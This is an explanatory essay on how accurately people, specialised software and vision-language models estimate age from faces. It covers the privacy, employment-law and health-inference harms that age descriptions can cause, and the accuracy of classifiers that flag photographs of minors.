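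The results for ethnicity are weaker. Among people aged 15 to 55, observers underestimated the ages of Asian people more than those of others. Among people up to 25, they overestimated the ages of the African and African American group more than those of white people. But that group had only 231 faces, compared with 6,686 white faces, and Clapés and colleagues did not know the observers' ethnicity. The differences could come from the faces, from observers being less familiar with them, or from both.

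Clapés and colleagues found that neutral faces misled observers least, but researchers disagree about what a smile does. An earlier psychology study concluded that happy people look younger. But Ganel, Sofer and Goodale (2022), in *Biases in human perception of facial age are present and more exaggerated*, report that people look older when they smile, because smiling wrinkles the skin around their eyes. Yet participants in such experiments believed they had rated the smiling faces as younger. The newer evidence is more convincing, because each participant saw each person only once, either smiling or neutral. In the earlier study, participants saw the same people several times with different expressions, so they could have remembered their previous answers.

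Old photographs also make people look older. The 55-year-old whom observers judged to be 71 was in an old photograph. Clapés and colleagues don't explain the effect, and they had only 601 old photographs, too few to study it much further. Dated clothes and hairstyles may remind observers of people who are old now. The effect is a reason to be careful about calling someone "elderly" when describing a 1950s picture in a family album.

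### How well one person guesses

In Clifford, Watson and White (2018), *Two sources of bias explain errors in facial age estimation*, 30 students guessed the ages of Australians between 7 and 70 from passport photographs. Their root mean square error, which gives large misses more weight than mean absolute error does, was 8.36 years. If the errors follow a bell curve, this corresponds to a mean absolute error of about 6.7 years. Covering a third of the face raised the root mean square error to 9.64 years, and covering half raised it to 10.79, so someone describing a half-covered face should widen an age range by nearly 30%.

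The students' guesses also drifted towards the age of the previous face, by up to 3.3 years, so a man of 40 looks a little older after a run of pensioners. Clifford and colleagues attribute their participants' errors to this drift and to the pull towards middle age. Their model explains about 95% of the variance in age estimates, but it also includes each face's real age, which is bound to explain most of that variance. The pull towards middle age was about 1.5 years at its strongest. Together the two biases add up to less than five years, which is too little to explain a typical error of more than eight.

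Much of the rest comes from people who simply don't look their age. For any face, the average squared error of individual guesses is the square of the gap between mean guess and real age, plus the square of the guesses' spread. Foitos, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Disentangling Model and Human Data Uncertainty in Apparent Facial Age Estimation*, trained neural networks on the APPA-REAL guesses and estimated the typical spread at 4.2 years. If the gaps follow a bell curve, their average of 5.98 years corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7.5. One person's typical error should then be

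√(7.5² + 4.2²) ≈ 8.6 years

which is close to the 8.36 that Clifford and colleagues measured on different photographs. Pooling many guesses removes the 4.2 years of disagreement but reduces the typical error only from 8.6 years to 7.5.

Agreement among observers is a poor guide to accuracy, especially for old faces. In their 2026 experiments, Ganel and colleagues measured separately how much guesses varied around each face's mean and how far they were from the person's real age. The variation increased with real age up to about 60 and then decreased, perhaps because old faces offer more signs of age. The error kept increasing, so observers can agree closely that a 79-year-old woman looks 72.

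### How well software guesses

Between 2020 and 2022, Ganel, Sofer and Goodale ran 480 photographs through 21 age estimation programs and compared the results with the guesses of 30 students. Averaging their figures for men and women gives these mean absolute errors, in years:

| Faces | Students | 21 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 20–40, neutral | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Aged 20–40, smiling | 5.2 | 6.4 |
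| Aged 40–60, neutral | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Aged 40–60, smiling | 6.7 | 6.0 |
| Aged 60–80, neutral | 7.1 | 8.1 |
| Aged 60–80, smiling | 7.3 | 9.6 |

The programs were less accurate than the students overall, though they did better on middle-aged faces. They did badly on old faces, partly because five of them never gave an age above 69. Accuracy also varied a great deal among the programs. Microsoft's face-analysis service, tested before the company withdrew its age estimates, was off by an average of 5.4 years, compared with 6.2 for the students, but it missed the ages of older women by about ten years.

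Vision-language models now estimate age better than most programs built specially for the task. In February 2026, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026, *Out of the box age estimation through facial imagery*) tested 12 vision-language models and 22 specialised ones. Each model received 1,100 photographs, 400 from one dataset and 100 from each of seven others. The prompt to the vision-language models asked for the person's age as "ONLY a single integer" and didn't specify real or apparent age.

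The vision-language models had a mean absolute error of 5.65 years, against 9.88 for the specialised ones. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview had the lowest error, at 4.32 years, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest of the vision-language models, at 6.80. MiVOLO, which uses the body as well as the face, was the only specialised model near the top, at 5.10. Ren and colleagues tested only those specialised models whose trained versions anyone can download, so better ones may exist.

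One of the eight datasets was APPA-REAL. Ren and colleagues describe its labels as apparent ages, although ChaLearn supplies both apparent and real ages. The researchers probably scored the models on how old people looked in that dataset and on recorded ages in the others. This makes little difference to the averages. Without APPA-REAL, the best model's error would be 4.35 years instead of 4.32, and the average error for vision-language models would be 5.70 instead of 5.65.

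Ren and colleagues gave each dataset equal weight when they averaged the results, so the 400 photographs from AgeDB, the hardest dataset for the best model, together count only as much as the 100 from FG-NET, the easiest. Weighting every photograph equally would raise the best model's error to about 4.6 years.

The choice of photographs probably also makes the models look more accurate than they are. Several of the datasets consist of celebrity pictures, and Ren and colleagues suspect that vision-language models sometimes recognise the person and recall their biography, as Gemma 3 did with Will Smith. That wouldn't help with photographs of strangers. However, some recorded ages in the celebrity datasets are wrong, which makes every model look less accurate than it is.

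Sajib and colleagues tested older models for VLAgeBench, and the best of them did about as well. On UTKFace, a dataset that both benchmarks used, GPT-4o had an error of 4.93 years, and Ren and colleagues measured 4.94 for the much newer GPT-5.2. On FG-NET, the errors were 3.73 and 3.66 years. Ren and colleagues used only 100 photographs from each dataset, so they could have missed a small improvement, but a large one is unlikely. Models released since February 2026 may do better.

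Specialised software makes smaller errors on official photographs. NIST, the US standards agency, tests algorithms that companies submit to it. In 2014 the best had a mean absolute error of 4.3 years. By October 2024, an algorithm from the French company Idemia had errors of about 2.8 years on photographs from applications and border crossings, according to Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation*. Those figures average the results for both sexes at 13 ages. In an update on 13 February 2026, ROC's algorithm had an error of 2.5 years for South Asian females, the lowest of any submission for that group, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. However, most photographs that people ask a chatbot to describe have worse lighting and more unusual angles than a passport picture.

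### Why learning from looks can help with real ages

Clapés and colleagues trained the same simple neural network twice on the APPA-REAL faces, once with real ages and once with the average of people's guesses. It estimated real ages better after training on the guesses, with an error of 13.6 years compared with 14.6. Both results are poor because the network was basic and had few examples, but other researchers have found the same effect with better networks.

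Two women may both look 40 when one is 34 and the other is 46. A network trained on their real ages must learn to give very different answers for similar faces, and it may rely on an irrelevant detail, such as an earring, to tell them apart. If it is trained on apparent ages instead, both women are labelled 40, and it can learn what a face of about 40 looks like. Clapés and colleagues similarly argue that people with the same apparent age look more alike than people with the same real age, and that apparent ages include fewer extreme mismatches between face and label.

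A network trained on observers' estimates also learns their mistakes. If observers underestimate older people's ages by five years, the network will too. *Apparent and real age estimation in still images with deep residual regressors* describes a way to correct these errors with two networks. One predicts apparent age, and the other predicts how far that answer is from the real age. Adding the two outputs gives the final estimate.

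Clapés and colleagues used a simpler correction, based on the average gap for people of a similar age or with a similar amount of makeup. The makeup correction reduced the network's error from 13.6 years to 11.8. In one case, the network estimated that a 36-year-old who looked 32.5 was 32, and a correction of about three years raised the estimate to 35. But a correction cannot fix an estimate that is far off. The network estimated that a 60-year-old who looked 52 was 27, and adding ten years still left the estimate 23 years too low.

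Training on apparent ages instead of real ones seems to help less as networks improve. Jacques Junior, Ozcinar and colleagues (2019), in *On the effect of age perception biases for real age regression*, trained a standard network on APPA-REAL. Its error in estimating real age was 9.2 years when trained on apparent ages and 10.4 when trained on real ages. With a better design that also received information about gender, ethnicity, expression and makeup, the errors were 7.5 and 7.8. With enough examples, real ages would probably be the better labels, because people who look old for their age would balance those who look young, while observers' biases would remain in the apparent ages.

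Vision-language models have probably learned from both apparent and chronological age. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models pick up age from captions that mention a "grandmother", a "toddler" or a "college student". Some caption writers know the people in their pictures, but many are describing strangers and can judge age only by appearance.

### Good at one kind of age and poor at the other

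A model can predict observers' guesses well without getting close to real ages. *Deep Modeling of Human Age Guesses for Apparent Age Estimation* presents a model trained on the whole range of guesses for each APPA-REAL face instead of only their mean. On average, the model's predictions were within 3.69 years of the apparent age, while the mean guesses were 5.98 years from the real age.

For people wearing makeup, Jacques Junior and colleagues' final model predicted apparent age with an error of 4.6 years and real age with an error of 7.4. For people without makeup, the errors were 6.9 and 7.3 years. Makeup seems to make apparent age easier to predict, but not real age. The model was also slightly better at predicting apparent age for women than for men, with errors of 6.0 and 6.3 years, but much worse at predicting women's real ages than men's, with errors of 8.1 and 6.6 years.

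A model that recognises someone can give their real age correctly and still be wrong about how old they look. Suppose it identifies an actress of 60 who looks 45, works out the year from the film poster behind her, and answers 60. That is her real age, but it is 15 years too high if the question was how old she looks. A low error on celebrities' recorded ages is therefore weak evidence that a model can describe how old people look.

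Researchers also haven't settled whether the best models now estimate real age better than a crowd of people does. In 2017, the crowd's mean guess for the APPA-REAL faces was more accurate than the best two-network model by about 0.7 years. Gemini 3 Flash has an error of 4.09 years on the same database, compared with the crowd's 5.98. But Ren and colleagues seem to have scored the model against apparent ages rather than real ones, so the two errors may not be comparable.

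### How often "in her thirties" is right

A model's mean absolute error can be used to estimate how often an age range is correct if we assume that its errors follow a bell curve, that it overestimates as much as it underestimates, that its errors are equally large at every age, and that the photographs include similar numbers of people at each nearby age. The standard deviation σ is then the mean absolute error times √(π/2) (about 1.25). For the best model, an error of 4.32 years gives a standard deviation of 5.4 years, and the vision-language average of 5.65 years gives 7.1 years.

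If the model's estimate is *x*, the chance that the person is really in their thirties is

P = Φ((40 − x) / σ) − Φ((30 − x) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For an estimate of 35 and the smaller error, the thirties extend five years either way, or 0.92 standard deviations, which covers about 64% of the curve.

| Estimate | Chance of being in their thirties (error of 4.32 years) | Chance of being in their thirties (error of 5.65 years) |
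|---|---|---|
| 30 | 47% | 42% |
| 31 | 53% | 45% |
| 33 | 61% | 50% |
| 35 | 64% | 52% |

Averaged over all estimates from 30 to 40, the chance that the person is really in their thirties is 58% for the best model and 49% for the average one. A typical vision-language model's description "She is in her thirties" is therefore wrong about real age about half the time. Even with the best model, a person estimated to be 31 has about a 41% chance of still being in their twenties.

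Assuming a bell curve does little harm. For the best algorithm of 2014, which had an error of 4.3 years, a bell curve predicts that 65% of estimates would be within five years of the real age, and NIST measured 67%. The bell curve fits GPT-4o's errors on UTKFace less well. It predicts that 58% of estimates would be within five years, but 66% were, and the large misses were larger than predicted. A Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails, fits these errors better. With that distribution, the best model's chances would be 69% for an estimate of 35 and 54% for an estimate of 31.

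Bias matters more, especially near the edge of a decade. If the model overestimates people of about this age by two years, the chance for an estimate of 31 falls from 53% to 41%. GPT-4o showed a bias in the other direction on FG-NET, where its answers were 3.3 years too low on average. Its mean absolute error was 3.7 years, so nearly all of its error came from underestimates.

Errors also vary with the age of the person in the photograph. Ren and colleagues found that the best vision-language models missed by less than three years for people aged 20 to 34, by four to six for those aged 35 to 64, and by five to ten for small children and people over 65. With an error of three years, "in her thirties" would be right 82% of the time when the estimate is 35 and 60% of the time when it is 31. For a woman in her seventies, naming the decade would be much less reliable than the table shows.

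The last assumption fails when the setting makes some ages more likely than others. If a model estimates that a student at a university graduation is 31, the student is more likely to be 27 than 35, because more graduates are 27. The model can correct for this if it takes the gown into account, but not if it considers only the face.

If a model's estimates of apparent age are off by 3.69 years on average, the same calculation gives "She looks to be in her thirties" a 72% chance of being true when the estimate is 35 and a 56% chance when it is 31. Saying "looks" therefore helps most when the estimate is near the middle of the decade.

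If the best model estimates that a woman is 31, a ten-year range centred on that estimate, such as "between her mid-twenties and mid-thirties", has a 64% chance of including her real age. For an 80% chance, the best model would need a range of about 14 years, and the average vision-language model would need one of about 18.

A description can sometimes avoid stating an age by comparing people. In *Quantifying Facial Age by Posterior of Age Comparisons* (2017), 30 volunteers guessed ages from FG-NET photographs and were within three years only 43% of the time. When they had to choose the older of two people more than ten years apart in age, they were right over 95% of the time. If a photograph shows a mother and her adult daughter, a describer is much more likely to be right writing "the older woman is holding the cake" than guessing either woman's age by decade.

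## Whether a hedged description can harm the person shown

Supporters of hedging conclude that "She looks to be in her fifties" cannot harm the woman described, because it includes only what an onlooker could see in the same photograph. She shows her face to everyone she passes in the street, and the description doesn't reveal her name, her birth date or anything else she might prefer to keep private. If she is 44, the description still isn't wrong, because it only states how old she looks.

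Most hedged descriptions of most adults do no harm. But a reader may have the description without the photograph, and a company can store a description and search for it years later, long after people in the street would have forgotten the face. A more basic problem is that a person can suffer because of how old she looks, which a hedged description still reports. The hedge only prevents a false claim about when she was born.

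### Employers judge candidates by how old they look

In *Looking Too Old?* (2016), participants decided whether to hire a fictitious candidate who was 50, 30 or of unstated age. Some learned the candidate's age from a date of birth, and others judged it from the photograph on the CV. Older-looking candidates seemed unhealthy and unfit, which made them seem less suited to the job and made participants less likely to hire them. Candidates who were older only by date of birth did not give that impression.

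According to the Swiss magazine Horizons, psychologists Kaufmann, Krings and colleagues took portraits of three men and three women who looked 30 for their hiring research and used ageing software to make them look about 50, so that each face served as its own comparison. In *Age Bias in Selection Decisions* (2017), they also varied birth dates and faces separately, so that an older candidate could have a younger face, or the reverse. They tested both human resources professionals and laypeople. According to Horizons' summary of the research, an older face suggests a lack of physical and mental fitness.

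If employers react more to a candidate's appearance than to their birth date, hedging a description with "looks" does not protect the candidate. However, these participants saw faces rather than descriptions, and "looks to be in her fifties" may suggest poor health less strongly than a lined face does. A recruiter who already has the portrait also learns little from the description.

The description matters more when the recruiter doesn't have the portrait. Krings suggests banning profile photographs from the networking sites that recruiters use. If an employer removes portraits from job applications but forgets to remove the software-written descriptions of them, a recruiter who reads "a smiling woman who looks to be in her fifties" still gets the information the employer was trying to withhold.

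### Perceived age in UK and US law

In the UK, a recruiter who rejects a 44-year-old woman because she looks as if she is in her fifties cannot defend the decision by pointing out that she is 44. Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes, says the law covers "perceived" age, which means thinking that someone is an age they are not. According to the official notes to the *Equality Act 2010* (2010), direct discrimination also covers people "wrongly thought" to have a protected characteristic.

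The case is less clear when the recruiter knows that she is 44 and simply dislikes how old she looks, because that recruiter has no false belief about her age. In an example from Acas, a manager refuses to interview Jaz, who is 25 but looks younger, because Jaz does not *look* old enough to be a supervisor. Acas calls this discrimination without considering whether the manager knew Jaz's real age, so its view seems broad enough to cover this recruiter.

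Bisom-Rapp and Sargeant point out in *Diverging Doctrine, Converging Outcomes* that age is the only protected characteristic for which UK law lets an employer justify direct discrimination.

The main US federal law, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967, prohibits employers from discriminating "because of such individual's age". The act protects only people who are 40 or older, according to the office that handles workplace rights in Congress (OCWR, 2019). A 38-year-old woman who loses a job because she looks 50 therefore has no claim under the act, although she could bring a claim in the UK.

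A woman of 44 is old enough to sue under the US Age Discrimination in Employment Act, but her employer might argue that it acted on her appearance, not her age. How far the act covers mistaken beliefs about age is less clear than in the UK. US disability law protects people whom an employer "regards as" disabled. Senn (2009), in *Perception over Reality*, argued for extending that protection to federal employment discrimination law more widely, which suggests that other workers could not yet count on it.

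### Looking old as a sign of poor health

Ganel and colleagues argue that apparent age is a marker of the body's condition as well as a clue to real age. The best-known evidence is a Danish study, *Perceived age as clinically useful biomarker of ageing* (Christensen, Thinggaard and colleagues, 2009), in which nurses guessed the ages of 1,826 twins aged 70 or over from photographs taken in 2001. By January 2008, 675 had died. Among twins of the same sex and real age, each extra year of apparent age was associated with a death rate about 8% higher. By that figure, looking five years older was associated with a rate about 47% higher.

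Guesses by people without medical training (young male student teachers and women in their seventies and eighties) also predicted survival in a smaller set of 387 twin pairs. But doctors can measure much of what the guessers saw. When Christensen and colleagues took account of grip strength and other physical and mental tests, the 8% fell to 3%.

In pairs of non-identical twins, the greater the difference in apparent age, the more likely the older-looking twin was to die first. Identical twins did not show this pattern, so Christensen and colleagues infer that some of the same genes influence both looks and survival. An insurer who treated an old-looking face as proof of an unhealthy life could therefore be penalising people for their genes.

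Software can detect the same sign. In *FaceAge, a deep learning system to estimate biological age from face photographs*, Bontempi, Zalay and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 56,304 photographs of presumably healthy people and tested it on 6,196 cancer patients. They call its output "biological age", meaning the condition of the body, but the model learned from chronological ages. If it estimates that a 65-year-old patient is 75, they assume the difference reflects the patient's health and not simply the model's error.

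Among 4,906 patients at a Dutch clinic, each extra decade of estimated age was associated with a 15% higher death rate, after adjustment for real age, sex and type of cancer. If half of a group survived to a certain date, about 45% of otherwise similar patients who looked ten years older would do so. That difference could matter to a doctor considering a harsh treatment, but it is weak evidence about any one person's survival.

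The study's most quoted result is that cancer patients looked 4.79 years older. The paper's summary presents this as a comparison with people without cancer, but the results section compares the patients with their own real ages. This matters because patients without cancer also looked older than they were, by a median of 3.41 years, compared with 4.55 for those with cancer. Part of the gap may come from the clinics' photographs, which differ from the pictures of well-known people used to train the model. The model's estimates for healthy people over 60 were also off by an average of 4.09 years, so a gap of four or five years in one person may be ordinary error.

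Large gaps between apparent and chronological age are more informative than small ones. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Predicting cancer outcomes with a selfie* (2026), 65% of more than 24,000 cancer patients in a follow-up study looked older than they were. Patients who looked at least five years younger than their age did significantly better, and those who looked at least ten years older did significantly worse. Hugo Aerts, one of the study's leaders, says the original model gave a "noisier" signal for smaller gaps.

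A description reveals none of this to someone who doesn't know the person's real age. "She looks to be in her seventies" gives a stranger no reason to think that the woman is ill. But her insurer has her birth date, and if she is 62, it can work out that she looks at least eight years older than her age. An age range hides most small gaps, which mean little, but not the large ones that best predict survival. Bontempi and colleagues warn that insurers might use such estimates to decide whom to cover, and that companies might use them to target health advertising.

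A study by Bontempi and colleagues also weakens the claim that a model adds nothing an onlooker lacks. Ten hospital staff and researchers looked at photographs of 100 patients with incurable cancer and predicted who would be alive in six months. They scored 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the patients' medical charts they scored 0.74, and the clinicians reached 0.80 when they also had a risk model that used FaceAge. That model included medical facts as well as the face, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to FaceAge. But one onlooker evidently learns little about survival from one face, and software might detect more. Mass General Brigham's *AI Tool Uses Face Photos to Estimate Biological Age*, from the hospital group that led the work, says that FaceAge needs further research before doctors could use it.

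### Hearing that one looks old

Suppose a 60-year-old woman sends a model a photograph of herself and asks how old she looks. If it answered "You are 70", she would know it was wrong. The hedged answer, "You look about 70", is more accurate, but it can hurt more because she can't refute it with her birth date.

A blind woman may be unable to check an AI model's description of her age except against what other people are willing to tell her, whereas a sighted woman can look in a mirror. Be My AI's early testers wanted to check their own appearance, so blind users will regularly be in this position. The few recorded reactions range from delight at being called young to annoyance at being called "an old woman", and they don't show how often such remarks hurt.

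Refusing to answer would be a poor remedy, because the woman asked, and a blind adult can decide as well as anyone whether she wants to know. But the answer should reflect the model's uncertainty. Even the best models are often wrong by several years for people her age, and an overestimate could describe her as looking much older than her friends think she does. If the light really is harsh, a reasonable answer would be "You look to be in your sixties, though the harsh light may be adding a few years."

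News about FaceAge may make such answers more alarming. As part of a clinical study, its developers have opened an online portal where the public can upload their own photographs for an assessment. People who have read about FaceAge might take a chatbot's "You look about 70" as a medical warning, although a chatbot's estimate has not had even FaceAge's limited testing. The developers are still working on FaceAge's accuracy for different skin types and for people who wear makeup or have had plastic surgery.

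A remark about age can also hurt when it is true and everyone present already knows it. In an example from Acas, a manager keeps offering a seat to Kim, the oldest person in the team, while everyone else stands. Kim finds this humiliating because it feels like "a silent comment on their age", and Acas says it could be harassment. A woman might reasonably feel the same if a colleague kept posting team photographs with AI-written captions that described her as "an older woman with her young colleagues", and changing the wording to "a woman who appears to be older" would not help.

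### Regulating the use and not the sentence

Some people conclude that models should be free to write a description and that rules should govern what people do with it. UK employment law works roughly like this. A recruiter may notice that an applicant looks 55, but may not reject her for it without a justification.

OpenAI's usage policies mostly follow the same approach. Besides the ban on classifying individuals by personal traits or biometric data, they prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including employment, housing and insurance. An employer could not let a model reject applicants on its own, whether it estimated their ages or only read their CVs. Human review offers limited protection, though, because the reviewer may also think that older-looking people are unfit. The phrase "inferring sensitive attributes" fits the approach less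 well because it describes a conclusion rather than a use. It appears as an example of evaluating or classifying people, so it most naturally covers sorting them rather than describing a scene. Microsoft's ban on inferring a "specific age" more clearly restricts the answer itself.

The EU's AI Act is the strongest example. Its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret it, list age among the categories into which software might sort people by their biometric data. (Marshalkin (2026), in *Position*, says the definition in Article 3 lists age, but the list is in a recital.) Yet the Act's ban on inferring certain traits from biometric data does not cover age. Legislators evidently knew that software could sort faces by age and chose not to prohibit it outright.

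A different prohibition does mention age. As OpenAI summarises it for customers, nobody may use AI to exploit people's vulnerabilities due to their age in a way that distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. A company that picked out old-looking faces and sent those people deceptive investment offers could break this rule, even if its software carefully hedged its descriptions of their age. The Act also classes software that filters job applications as high-risk, whichever traits it uses.

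How age estimation is used can matter a great deal. Marshalkin reports that in July 2025 the French data protection authority, CNIL, ruled that cameras estimating customers' ages in tobacco shops were "neither necessary nor proportionate". The cameras analysed every customer continuously, and processing the images locally without storing them was not enough to make this acceptable. CNIL's 2022 guidance allows facial age estimation online if users consent and the processing is local. The technique is much the same in both cases, but the shops' customers had no choice about being analysed, unlike people who upload their own photographs.

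### Whether estimating age processes biometric data

The rules are much stricter if age-estimation software processes biometric data. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, can then require explicit consent, the Illinois biometric law allows damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation, and the EU's AI Act may treat the software as high-risk.

Under the GDPR, data are biometric if they come from technical processing of someone's physical characteristics and "allow or confirm" that person's unique identification. Biometric data get the special protection for sensitive data only if an organisation processes them "for the purpose of" identifying someone. Age estimation usually does not have that purpose. In 2022 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), examined the age estimation company Yoti and concluded for this reason that the special protection did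 not apply. European regulators had taken a similar position in 2019 on cameras that only classify people by age or gender.

The ICO did not decide whether the data were biometric. Its 2024 guidance says that data may be biometric if someone could use them to identify a person, even if nobody intends to. While a model estimates an age, it converts the face into long lists of numbers and discards them a moment later. If those numbers could identify the person, they might count as biometric data despite existing so briefly.

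Marshalkin tested this by using such numbers from 14 models to judge whether two photographs showed the same person. The 14 included the age estimators and, for comparison, a face-recognition system. The test was set to count 1% of pairs showing different people as matches. At that setting, the face-recognition system missed 0.23% of the true matches in the easiest set of photographs. The age estimators missed between 27% and 95%. Marshalkin concludes that age estimators cannot identify people and so do not process biometric data.

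The evidence is useful, but Marshalkin overstates it by calling the age estimators "at or near chance". Random guessing would miss 99% of the true matches, while the best age estimator, which Marshalkin's employer Sumsub sells, missed 27%. When Marshalkin trained an additional component on photographs labelled by identity, that figure fell to 2%, although the system still missed 67% of matches between photographs of the same person taken decades apart. Marshalkin replies that the additional component creates a different system. An ordinary photograph also contains enough information to identify someone, and the GDPR doesn't treat it as biometric data until somebody processes it to do so. This is a good reply if a company discards the numbers, but it is weaker if the company keeps them.

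The results don't transfer to the models that people ask to describe photographs. Marshalkin tested no chatbots, and accepts that a model built on a face-recognition system would still be able to identify people. A vision-language model may learn to recognise faces without anyone intending it to, as Gemma 3 did with Will Smith. It is still unclear whether such a model processes biometric data when it mentions a stranger's age. Hedging doesn't affect the answer, because "She is 54" and "She looks to be in her fifties" can come from the same processing of her face.

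### The same answer to three requests

Imagine that a model gives the answer "She looks to be in her fifties" in response to three different requests:

| Request | Effect of the answer | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| A blind user asks what is in a holiday photograph | The user can picture the scene | Answer |
| An employer asks for help sorting job applicants' portraits by age | The employer can reject people for looking old | Refuse to sort |
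| An archivist asks for tags for 40,000 photographs | People can find pictures, but the guesses stay on record | Use broad tags and label them as estimates |

Refusing to describe the holiday photograph would protect nobody, because the user is unlikely to treat the woman worse for looking 55. The employer's request is unacceptable however the model words the age, because the employer can filter by "fifties" as easily as by "54".

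The archive is a harder case because the harm depends on whose photographs are in it. If they are street scenes from the 1920s, hardly anyone in them is still alive to be harmed, and the main risk is error, since observers tend to overestimate ages in old photographs. But if a company tags its staff portraits by apparent age, a manager could search for everyone who looks over 60. The personnel department knows their birth dates, so it could work out who looks old for their age.

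If the company has photographed its staff every year, exact age estimates might suggest whose health is failing. In a second FaceAge study, described in the Harvard Gazette, researchers compared photographs of 2,276 cancer patients from two courses of radiotherapy. The median gap between estimated and real age grew from 0.99 to 1.85 years. Among patients treated twice within a year, those whose faces aged fastest survived a median of 4.1 months, compared with 6.5 months for those whose facial ageing slowed. These patients were seriously ill, and staff portraits are unlikely to reveal as much. Even so, the company has little reason to store exact estimates when "adult" would be enough for most searches.

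The ICO advises organisations to record AI inferences about people as statistically informed guesses rather than facts, and to note where they came from. A label such as "looks 50–59, estimated by software from this photograph" follows that advice. It helps an employee whose record would otherwise give the wrong age, as long as the label stays intact when the record is copied or summarised. It does not protect employees from a manager who is searching for people who look old.

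### When the model cannot see the use

Uses are harder to regulate when the model can't tell them apart. If the employer leaves out the word "applicants" and uploads one portrait at a time, each request looks like the blind user's.

Supporters of the use-based view can reply that the model is not the only safeguard. The company that runs it can see when one account sends 5,000 portraits of different people in an afternoon, each with the same request. It may also know what the customer's app is for, because developers usually describe the app in their instructions to the model. Many people also don't hide their purpose. A model that refuses to rank applicants by age will stop an employer who had not thought about discrimination, even if it doesn't stop one determined to discriminate.

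An employer who hides the purpose still breaks the law where it covers perceived age. Rejected applicants can compare who got interviews, and they don't need to prove that a model mentioned anyone's age. Refusing to describe any adult's age would make this employer's work a little harder, but it would also deny blind users that information about people in their holiday photographs.

The reply is much weaker when an employer runs an open model on its own computers. It also fails when the use is harmful but legal. Under the US federal act, an employer can reject the 38-year-old woman because she looks 50, so a rule against unlawful uses would not help her. A company that wants to protect her has to write terms that prohibit sorting people by apparent age, even where it is legal.

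## Photographs of people who may be under eighteen

A five-year error in estimating a 16-year-old's age can lead a model to apply the rules for adults to a photograph of a child, although the same error does no harm for most adults. Developers therefore want stricter rules for pictures of minors. Even Jang, who argued against broad restrictions, made an exception for people under 18.

A total ban on age inference would make the stricter rules impossible to apply. A model that refuses to edit photographs of children has to judge whether anyone in the photograph looks like a child, which is an age inference. Without it, a developer could only apply the refusal to every photograph, which would stop adults from editing their own pictures, or to none.

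### How OpenAI checks for children

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a check of this kind. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT the ability to create and edit realistic images, it did not at first allow edits to uploaded photographs of children. To enforce the rule, it built a classifier that labels each upload "no photorealistic person", "photorealistic adult" or "photorealistic child". A picture of an adult with a child counts as "child". OpenAI tuned the classifier to choose "child" in borderline cases, knowing that it would sometimes flag young-looking adults.

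In a test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier recognised 97% of the 1,113 realistic images of children and missed about 33. It correctly labelled only 77.6% of the 919 realistic images of adults and mislabelled about 206. It overlooked only about 1% of realistic people, so it must have labelled nearly all of those 206 adults as "child".

The test set contained more children than adults, but ordinary uploads probably don't. Suppose one upload in ten shows a child, and the classifier makes errors at the same rates. Of every 100 uploads, it would flag nearly all of the 10 children and about 20 of the 90 adults, so two-thirds of the people it flagged would be adults. (The proportion would be lower if OpenAI deliberately tested it on young-looking adults.)

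A supporter of refusal could let the classifier detect children and ban only the model's statements about age. This rule is coherent, but it fails when a user asks why the software blocked an edit, because the honest answer is that somebody in the picture looks as if they may be under 18.

OpenAI still checks images this way. According to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a monitoring model examines the images a user supplies and the finished picture, and the company runs several sets of evaluations for "higher-risk categories around minors". The card gives separate results for sexual content, violence and other categories, but not for minors.

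### How often models place minors at 18 or over

The false adult rate is the share of people under 18 whom an estimator places at 18 or over. Ren and colleagues calculated it for the models in their February 2026 benchmark, along with the share of adults whom each model placed under 18. These are some of the results:

| Model | Minors placed at 18 or over | Adults placed under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6 | 16.3% | 3.5% |
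| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 19.2% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 20.4% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0% | 2.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 28.8% | 2.1% |
| MiVOLO (specialised) | 21.2% | 2.5% |
| DeepFace (specialised) | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| FaceXFormer (specialised) | 1.9% | 49.8% |

The first five are vision-language models. Among the models of this type that Ren and colleagues list, Seed-1.6 had the lowest false adult rate and Kimi-K2.5 the highest. FaceXFormer misses almost no minors, but only because it mistakes half of all adults for minors. DeepFace mistakes minors for adults and would be useless for protecting children.

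The ranking of the vision-language models is unreliable because the test seems to have included only about 104 minors. That number fits the percentages, and it means Seed-1.6 missed 17 minors and Kimi-K2.5 missed 30. A measured miss rate of 19% could easily be 12% or 27% in a larger test.

The rates also combine toddlers, whom hardly anyone would take for adults, with 17-year-olds. If half of the minors were small children and no model mistook any of them for an adult, the false adult rates among the older half would be between 33% and 58%. Models therefore probably do much worse with teenagers than the table suggests, at least when any estimate of 18 or more counts as adult.

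### How much margin an estimate needs

A developer can miss fewer minors by treating people as possible minors unless the estimate is well above 18. How far above depends on the size of the model's errors. The assumptions used earlier for "in her thirties" also work here: the errors follow an unbiased bell curve, with a standard deviation σ of 5.4 years for the best model, and every real age near the estimate is equally likely. If the estimate is *x*, the chance that the person is under 18 is

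P = Φ((18 − x) / σ)

where Φ again gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. An estimate of 21 is three years above the line, or 0.56 standard deviations, and 29% of the curve lies beyond that point. The last column repeats the calculation with a smaller standard deviation.

| Estimated age | Chance of being under 18 (σ = 5.4) | Chance of being under 18 (σ = 3.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 50% | 50% |
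| 21 | 29% | 21% |
| 25 | 10% | 3% |
| 30 | 1% | Under 0.1% |

The smaller figure is included because real errors vary with age. For people aged 20 to 34, the best models' average error is under three years, and the smaller figure is the largest consistent with that.

Bias can matter more than the size of the errors. If a model overestimated the age of everyone near 18 by five years, as the APPA-REAL observers did with teenage girls, a person it estimated to be 21 would have a 64% chance of being under 18, and a person it estimated to be 25 would have a 36% chance.

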